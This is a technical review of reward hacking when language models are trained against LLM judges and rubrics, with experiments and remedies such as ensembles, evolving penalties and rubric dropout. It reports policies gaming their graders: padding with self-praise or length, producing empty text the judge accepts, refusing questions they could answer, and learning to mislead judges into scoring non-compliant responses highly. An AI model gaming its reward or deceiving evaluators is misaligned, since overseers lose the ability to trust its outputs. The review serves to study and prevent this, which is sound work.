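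A reward only selects among answers the model already gives, and the grader is absent when the trained model answers a new question. In one set of runs, the model was rewarded for matching its own majority answers, with no judge or labels, and it did about as well as when it was trained with the real answer key.

The form of an answer did spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. With the judge based on OLMo-2, Llama began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, its answers doubled in length, and a third of those that had been wrong were now marked right. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because an answer counts as right if it contains the accepted phrase, and a longer answer is more likely to contain it.

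### How eleven rejections removed a category

A policy can also learn to stop answering a whole kind of question that it could answer before. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 attempts. Yue and Vance then trained it with the Qwen judge at the strictest threshold, and it answered "I don't know" in all six runs. It did the same for the Ottoman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had known, compared with only 1% of the capitals of present-day states. None of the questions about former states had appeared in training.

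The training set contained 17 questions about capitals of former states. The policy could answer 12 correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The rejections came from the judge's acceptance threshold rather than a lack of knowledge. For example, the judge gave Rome a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but it accepted only answers above 98%.

With a group baseline, such a rejection can strongly reinforce a non-answer. If seven of eight responses name the right capital and the judge rejects them all, the single "I don't know" gets an advantage of +2.65. The policy can give "I don't know" to every question of that kind, which it can't do with a memorised answer.

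To check that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance removed the judge. They copied another judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the 12 known capitals:

| Verdicts against the 12 known capitals | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and Llama's refusal rates in the two runs with no rejections were 9% and 54%. The result was clearer in a second version, which used a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when this grader accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them. Each condition had three runs, and the results of the two conditions did not overlap.

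Strictness alone accounts for some of the loss. When Yue and Vance rejected right answers at random until the policies abstained equally often, Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. With the four judges they tested at the strictest threshold, Llama refused 89% to 98% and Qwen 53% to 82%.

The policies also separated former states from present-day ones more sharply than the judges had. Of the capitals that Llama named correctly, the OLMo judge rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones, while the policy it trained refused 89% and 5%.

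When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so the knowledge was still there. The judges' policies refused different known answers from the policies with random rejections, but no more in total (25.5 per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6), so ordinary monitoring would miss the change.

As with capitals, the judges tended to reject right answers about which country a place is in. Policies trained with the judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 attempts. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained on the answer key refused 3%.

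A jury of judges did not help. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when Yue and Vance made it equally strict, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 known capitals, and the policies trained with it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the new ones. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

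Policies trained by more knowledgeable graders did better. Those trained on verdicts from Sonnet, or from the judge with the reference at its normal threshold, refused none of the capitals they had known. At the strictest threshold, even the judge with the reference passed on its own pattern of rejections to the policies it trained.

An answer key can cause similar damage. For one of the three question sets, the key consisted of short reference strings that wrongly rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers. The rejections were spread over all kinds of question, and the policies learned to refuse to answer all kinds of question. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything.

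These results cover only short factual answers, and a KL penalty kept the policies close to the untrained models. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of answers to new questions changed, so the finding that single verdicts do not carry over to new questions may not hold under less constrained training. Yue and Vance also tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections there did not concentrate on particular categories, so it remains open whether the results extend beyond factual questions.

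### A judge with one known bias

Open-ended tasks have no key, so researchers cannot see directly how much of a judge's score is bias. Wang and colleagues, whose judge gives a bonus for self-praise, solve this by adding the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. The first scores the response against a rubric. The second only detects a chosen feature and returns 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy trains on

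training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature detected

Because the software records the two parts separately, the rubric score can serve as the reference reward.

The researchers tested four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on medical conversations, for a total of eight runs. They date the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which the training reward has diverged from the rubric score and the feature is common among high-scoring responses.

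The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing largely followed how often the feature accompanied good responses early in training. Wang and colleagues measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that any other response has it. If a fifth of good responses and a third of the others contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.5, and the ratio would be 0.5.

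| Task | Feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A feature that often appears in good responses gets reinforced along with them, even before the bonus has much effect. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage expresses the same idea. But in CHERRL, features that were less common in good responses also spread, although they took longer. The evidence for this relationship comes from six runs, one for each combination, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common the feature was to begin with.

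The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings in the instruction tasks or the bonus for layout in the medical tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them, and that it might have done so with much longer training.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. The layout bonus was the exception because the policy had trouble producing the layout. Even when a prompt asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. Setting the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 did not change the order in which the policy discovered the features.

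Wang and colleagues then tested the finished models on IFBench, a test of instruction following, on HealthBench, and on Arena-Hard, whose scores come from an LLM judge:

| Training reward | IFBench, trained on instructions | Arena-Hard, same models | HealthBench, trained on medical tasks | Arena-Hard, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
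| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Bonus for blessing | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

On the medical tasks, the bonuses for words and blessings erased much of the gain from training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model 6.7 points worse than before training. On the instruction tasks, every bonus the model exploited left it worse than before training.

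Someone looking only at Arena-Hard scores would have missed some of this. Among the models trained on instructions, the self-praising one had the best Arena-Hard score and the worst IFBench score. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge also favored the habits the model had learned.

The added biases are stronger and more regular than most natural ones. Half a point is a lot when Wang and colleagues count any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. The second judge checks only for the feature. The experiment shows how a policy takes over a bias, but the onsets and losses don't apply to an ordinary judge.

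### Judge errors and rubric errors

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study by Scale AI, measures what happens with ordinary judges. It separates the judge's errors from errors in the rubric, such as a missing criterion. If a rubric asks for two side effects of a painkiller and a response correctly names two but invents a third, even an accurate judge gives full credit, because no criterion forbids invented side effects.

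The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge credited for the first time since the last check. They then calculated what share of these, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected:

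| Task | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge with 82.9% agreement can still err often on the credits that training adds. Before training, the weak medical judge wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria, but among new credits, where training had just raised the reward, the share of errors was 39% from the start. The true shares may be higher, because an error counts only if all three panel members reject the criterion.

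The difference also appeared on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The policy trained by the weak medical judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained by the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316. The share of new credits that were wrong rose by about as much in policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters as in the smaller one.

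The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same types. Both judges credited responses that met only part of a criterion (36.0% of all cases), that implied a required statement without making it (34.6%), or that covered the right topic but not the specific claim (29.4%).

To study the rubric, the researchers kept the strong judge and changed how the panel evaluated the results. Panel members preferred the trained medical model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

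The cause may be that the rubrics mostly reward including content. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or being factually right. Listing ten facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the false or irrelevant statements that don't. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for content (from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults or being factually right (from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones.

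This explanation fits the numbers, but the researchers did not test it by training a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each combination of judge and task only once. Length bias probably doesn't explain the panel's preference for the untrained model, since LLM judges usually favor longer texts and this panel preferred the shorter ones. However, the researchers asked the judges to rate conciseness, which may have made them stricter about length than usual.

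Judge errors seem to add to the harm from rubric errors. Across all runs, the medical model's overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. For science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The stronger judge therefore cut the loss by more than half in both fields, and the remaining loss may come from the rubric.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that works through a response before scoring it might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 define what counts as good. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then rewarded for predicting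 its scores accurately. Liu and colleagues then trained policies on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the policies' responses.

Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the difference between reasoning judges and judges that scored directly in how well they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses. But when policies were trained with the direct-scoring judges, the training reward kept rising while the gold judge's score eventually fell, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. A policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters reached very high gold scores.

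Liu and colleagues ran three further tests to find the source of the reasoning judges' advantage. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's written reasoning worked less well. Judges that reasoned at greater length trained policies that the gold judge scored higher. Judges that scored directly still failed when given rubrics written by the gold judge.

When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring responses, however, they found that the policy had learned a systematic way to mislead judges into giving high scores to responses that did not do what the user had asked. The gold judge gave these responses high scores even though Liu and colleagues had added a rule against manipulative responses to its instructions after seeing such behaviour in early experiments.

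The method also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing section of a newer version of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, the policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. This placed it above o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, although it was based on Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model.

These results may arise because a direct judge has flaws that the gold judge doesn't share, and the policy exploits those first. A reasoning judge copies the gold judge more closely, and most of its remaining flaws are ones the gold judge also has. When the policy exploits these shared flaws, the reference reward rises along with the training reward. Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account but do not isolate it from other explanations.

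A policy doesn't always need skill to mislead a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into producing empty text that the judge accepted.

### What an evaluation by another judge can prove

In most of these experiments, the reference reward came at least partly from a language model. Some of the researchers compared that model's verdicts with people's:

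| Study | Source of the reference reward | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o, with the reference answer | Close agreement on 1,000 responses (Cohen's kappa 0.93) |
| Yue and Vance | Answer key, plus Claude Sonnet 5.5 for answers that the key rejects | Agreement on 93.1% of 189 answers |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Panel of three models | About as close to experts as experts are to one another |
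| Liu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Its score is the goal by definition |

A second, reference judge can expose the training judge's errors if it doesn't share them. If the training reward rises while the reference reward falls, the judges disagree about the new responses, and the policy was trained to raise only the training reward. This is good evidence of reward hacking, and both Huang and colleagues and the Scale AI study used it to detect hacking.

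If both rewards rise, the scores alone can't show whether the policy has improved or has found an error that both judges make. Using a second judge from another company offers some protection, but Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges are strongly correlated. Using the same model for both roles, as CHERRL does with Qwen3.5-27B, offers less. Any natural bias of that model is part of the supposedly clean rubric score, so the comparison can reveal only the bias that Wang and colleagues added.

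A judge that agrees with people on ordinary responses may still misjudge responses from a model trained against it. Huang and colleagues' human check used responses from models that had not been trained against the verifier. It shows that GPT-4o can recognise a correct answer in unusual notation, but a policy under training may write responses unlike any in the check. The human comparison would have to be repeated on responses from the end of training.

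One test that doesn't need another opinion about quality is to rephrase a response without changing its content and score it again. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy trained on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, so much of what it had learned was wording.

The Scale AI study puts the rubric into the prompt, has the policy write responses, and then uses the policy's own probabilities to calculate how much less probable those responses would be without the rubric. As this difference shrinks, what the policy writes without the rubric gets closer to what it writes with it. This measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With the weak judges, it stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's reward, while the training reward kept rising. The measure can't detect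 a flaw in the rubric, though, because a policy that satisfies a bad rubric perfectly would also show a small difference.

Wang and colleagues had a language-model agent search the training records for changes in the responses. They gave it the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version of the agent found the onset in all six runs, with errors totaling 120 steps. Two simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed three of the six, because a self-praising response looks normal unless it is compared with earlier ones.

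People can be misled too, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed, but they can notice things that no one thought to score. Liu and colleagues learned what their policy was doing by reading its responses, after both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 had given it excellent marks.

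## Combining checks with judges and correcting judge bias

Many tasks have no complete check, but developers can still limit how much a judge's errors affect the policy. They can give the judge fewer decisions, ask it narrower questions, correct its scores, or change how training uses them. Researchers have usually tested each remedy on one kind of error, and a remedy for random errors may not correct a consistent bias that the policy can learn to exploit.

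### Check first, judge second

The simplest combination applies a rule to every response and uses a model to re-examine only those the rule rejects. TinyV is a small model used this way. A matching rule for mathematics rarely accepts a wrong answer, so its acceptances can stand, and the model's mistakes affect only responses the rule rejected. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from this arrangement.

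Cai and colleagues measured why the rule should go first. They had a rule and an LLM verifier check Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| LLM verifier | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so the error rates ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ are higher. If half of the answers were right, the rule would have rejected 20.8% of the right ones. Youden's index J for the LLM verifier is at most 0.04 however many answers were right, which is barely better than random guessing. The verifier accepted one response that consisted mostly of the same empty answer box repeated.

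Cai and colleagues then trained four models with different rewards. The table gives their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| LLM judge alone | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rule, then TinyV | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
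| Rule, then TinyV, with a gradient correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The judge alone did worse than the rule every time and left the Llama model worse than it was before training. Adding TinyV to the rule helped only one of the four models. But TinyV rechecked only a random tenth of the rejections here, so most correct answers in an unusual form still received no reward. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gains from rechecking every rejection. Rechecking them all has its own risk, though, since the policy that Huang and colleagues trained learned to make such a second verifier accept empty text.

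HERO, a method from October 2025, also starts with the rule, but uses a learned score to rank responses within the correct set and within the incorrect set. Suppose correct answers get rewards between 0.9 and 1, and incorrect ones between 0 and 0.1, depending on the learned score. A confident wrong answer can then get at most 0.1, which is less than any correct answer gets. The learned score also lets the policy learn from groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong.

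In those groups, however, the narrow bands offer no protection from the judge's bias. If the rule rejects all eight answers, they differ only in their learned scores, and dividing by the standard deviation scales even small differences up to the usual size. A developer who combines the scores this way should drop the division or skip such groups. Multiplying the check by the learned score, as Damani and colleagues did for bug fixes, avoids the problem in all-wrong groups because every failed response gets zero, but it also removes the learned score's extra signal there.

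### Narrower questions for the judge

When a task has no rule for grading responses, developers can replace one overall grade with questions that leave less room for interpretation. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) reward a policy for meeting a checklist written for each instruction. Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) uses principles with yes-or-no answers, such as whether code is readable. Once a judgment is split up like this, a program can check some of the items, such as a word limit.

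Narrow questions can still be easy to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Dropout* that large sets of rubrics contain many generic criteria, such as whether a response is well organised. A policy can meet that criterion on every prompt by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

Developers can also add criteria that deduct points. AdvancedIF, which introduces a benchmark for following instructions, adds a fixed set of negative criteria to its training rubrics, including one against self-praise. The Scale AI study found that its own rubrics mostly reward including content, an imbalance that negative criteria address. But the deductions have to outweigh the judge's bias. In CHERRL, self-praise earned a bonus of 0.5, so a deduction of 0.2 would still have left a bonus of 0.3. Someone also has to foresee each fault and write a criterion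 for it.

### When a less accurate judge trains a better policy

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing the more accurate of two judges, or of two ways of asking the same judge, leads to better policies. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and science rubrics, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The judge marked each criterion as true or false in some runs and rated it from 0 to 10 in others. With four test sets, this made 16 comparisons.

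Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 cases, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. But Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, and found that rating made it less accurate in every setting.

The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. A rubric with five equally weighted true-or-false criteria allows only six different rewards, so at least two of eight responses must tie, and if all eight tie, the policy learns nothing from the group. Ratings reduced ties in every setting. But they also create small reward differences, which GRPO magnifies, so ratings should help only if those differences mostly reflect quality.

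Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge explained its verdict. Giving the verdict before the explanation trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker judge. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique, which then steers its verdict. This is consistent with the success of the reasoning judges in the previous section, because those judges had learned to reason from a stronger judge.

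Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-OSS-20B as its judge, the three arrangements scored 0.261, 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger model that graded the finished policies, is also from the same family as one of the training judges.

### Ensembles that set disputes aside

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. With the rubrics held fixed, the choice of judge moved the policy's HealthBench score by 4.3 points. They then combined two judges in a method called RaRE:

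1. Each judge rates a response from 1 to 5. The software reads the probability that the judge assigns to each rating and computes the average and the variance.
2. It combines the two averages, weighting each judge by 1/(1 + variance). A judge that is certain of a 4 has a weight of 1. One that is split evenly between 1 and 5 has an average of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83.
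3. If the judges differ by more than a set threshold, the software replaces the response's reward with the mean of the undisputed ones. The response's advantage is then zero, so it has no effect on the policy.

The threshold for the medical questions was 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The results on the English part of HealthBench show how much each step contributes:

| Training judge | HealthBench score |
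|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputes dropped | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputes dropped | 36.4% |

Simply averaging two judges' scores did worse than using the better judge alone. Dropping responses the judges disagreed on improved results for both pairs of judges, even though it removed only about 5% of responses in the Gemini and DeepSeek runs. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the best ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant over five runs.

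The medical gain may be partly luck. *Judging the Judges* chose the threshold using 1,000 conversations from HealthBench itself, and the scores in that test were erratic. The policy scored 31.4% with no responses dropped, 27.3% with 2% dropped, 33.0% with 5% dropped and 30.1% with 9% dropped. A real effect of the threshold would probably be smoother. GPT-4o-mini was also both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, although the best ensemble still ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the responses.

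Dropping examples on which two judges disagree can only remove errors that the judges don't share. Judges' errors are strongly correlated, so many biases will survive this filter. It can also remove cases where one judge correctly spots a dangerous error that the other misses.

For a known bias such as length, a direct penalty takes less compute than a second judge. In the same study, a length penalty cut the average response of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini from 3,869 to 1,815 characters. The policy scored 31.4% on the 1,000 conversations with the penalty and 29.6% without it.

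Arranging the comparisons in a ring is a simple remedy for position bias. With eight responses, the judge compares response 1 with response 2, response 2 with response 3, and so on, until it compares response 8 with response 1. Each response appears first once and second once, so a constant bonus for appearing first benefits all eight equally, and subtracting the group mean removes it. A ring takes eight comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. However, the reward is coarse, since each response can only win zero, one or two times. The ring also doesn't remove a preference for length or flattery, because that preference favours the same response in either position.

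### Repairing the reward model

A reward model usually ends with a weighted sum, r = w · h + b. Here h is a list of numbers that represents the response inside the model, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only w. They use pairs of responses, some rewritten to be longer or shorter, to learn which direction C in h corresponds to length, and do the same for traits such as confidence and flattery. They then reduce the weights along that direction:

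w′ = w − λ [(w · C)/(C · C)] C

With λ = 1, the weights no longer respond to C. For example, if w is (2, 1) and length lies along the second coordinate, the edited weights are (2, 0). For each new dataset, the method picks the traits that most affect the reward scores, without needing human preference labels.

The edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, a test of bias in reward models, and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. On a set of human comparisons in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, average accuracy rose by 18.0 points, but only from 32.8% to about 51%. That is close to chance, which means the edited models were no longer misled by style but still did not reliably pick the better answer.

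*BIASREDUCER* also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 rated policies trained with an edited reward model as less wordy and less sycophantic, at similar quality. That test used RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that the edits had improved most on the style comparisons, so other models may benefit less.

A repaired reward model can have further flaws that only appear during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on a reward model built from psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. They listed the habits a policy had picked up while training on it, then made about 15,000 new pairs, each with a good reply free of those habits and a reply that showed at least one. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and its original 30,000 examples.

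Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences (78.5% before, 78.6% after) and did not stop the reward hacking. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved at first and then got worse while its reward kept rising, and most of the habits it exploited were new.

### Penalties that follow the policy

Since the policy keeps finding new exploits, Baldo and colleagues change the reward while training is under way. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent responses every five steps, looks for bad habits among those that training is reinforcing, and writes a penalty for at most one new habit. A smaller judge checks every response against the current penalties. The reward is

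r(x, y) = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

If a reply scores 1.2 and triggers two penalties, its reward is 0.2. The software removes a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it.

They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on counselling and, separately, on short stories. Two outside benchmarks served as the reference:

| Task and benchmark | Reward model only: best, end | With penalties: best, end |
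|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69, 3.39 | 3.92, 3.84 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | 58.9, 56.0 | 62.1, 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". An occasional "Okay" is harmless, so a judge that sees one response at a time has no basis for scoring it lower. With penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty for it took effect, and then declined. Most of the common habits never disappeared completely.

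GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also graded the counselling benchmark, so it might have favoured replies without the faults it had listed. But when Kimi K3 graded instead, the final scores were 3.59 without penalties and 4.05 with them, a gap similar to the one under GLM 5.2. The counselling data and reward model are private, so outsiders can't repeat that half of the study.

Of the remedies in this section, evolving penalties most directly target errors that a policy learns to trigger. They work only after a habit has appeared in several responses, and only if the model reviewing those responses identifies the habit as a fault rather than a strength.

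### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues make a rubric harder to exploit without looking for specific exploits. At each training step, they drop a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria and compute the reward from the rest. They score all responses in a group on the same criteria so that the rewards are comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference, on medical and science benchmarks with their own rubrics. With the full rubric, the reference score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The table shows the average reference score late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

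| Model size | Medical: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout in most settings, so a developer who can recognise the peak and stop training there gains little from dropout.

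A simple example helps explain why randomly dropping criteria has a limited effect. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads by 4 points spread over four criteria with weight 1. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first response's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout makes the reward for a one-criterion trick more variable but doesn't lower its average relative to a broader lead, so the policy may still learn the trick, only more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

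Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If only one copy is dropped, the other still rewards the same trick. Dropping half of the criteria independently removes both copies only a quarter of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together removes both half of the time, and it gave better reference scores at every model size.

POW3R takes the opposite approach and gives extra weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. Late in training, its medical reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric with no remedy. One plausible reason is that responses differ most on a criterion while the policy is learning to exploit it.

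### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, a formula can compensate. Cai and colleagues call one version the backward correction. It replaces each pass-or-fail reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where the denominator is J. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. An accepted answer then earns (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one (0 − 0.1)/0.7, or −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. On average, the corrected rewards match those of a perfect verifier.

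Standard GRPO would undo this correction because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalization removes both changes. In a group of eight with two accepted answers, the corrected rewards are 1.29 for the accepted answers and −0.14 for the other six. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for the uncorrected rewards. A correction therefore has to come after normalization or replace it. Cai and colleagues replace it. They subtract the mean of the other responses' corrected rewards and, if they rescale the result, use a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's own standard deviation.

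Even then, subtracting the mean removes the shift and leaves only the division by J, which makes every update 1.43 times as large with the error rates above. This restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, but it doesn't change which responses the policy moves towards.

The second version, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It replaces the advantages with weights of ρ⁻ for accepted answers and ρ⁻ − 1 for rejected ones. With ρ⁻ = 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of right ones.

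Cai and colleagues estimate ρ⁻ during training from the answers that TinyV re-examines. Suppose the rule accepts 60 answers, and TinyV re-examines a random tenth of the rejected answers and overturns two rejections. Then the rule has probably wrongly rejected about 20 answers in all, and the estimate of ρ⁻ is 20/(60 + 20), or 25%. TinyV's mistakes distort this estimate.

Training with the forward correction beat the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points on the four models, but knowing the error rate may not explain the gain. Cai and colleagues note that adding any constant to the weights leaves the average update unchanged, so a wrong value of ρ⁻ would give the same average direction. The estimate affects training only through noise in small groups and clipping.

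Their experiments with artificial errors raise a similar doubt. In one, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction and rose to 31.2% or 31.9% with one. J was positive for every format, so on Rad and colleagues' theory the uncorrected run should also have improved, only more slowly. Llama-3.2-3B also lost more than 10 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training with uncorrected random errors. Both uncorrected runs look unstable, and the corrected runs may have done better because they left out the usual normalization. Repeating the training without normalization and without a correction based on error rates would separate the two effects.

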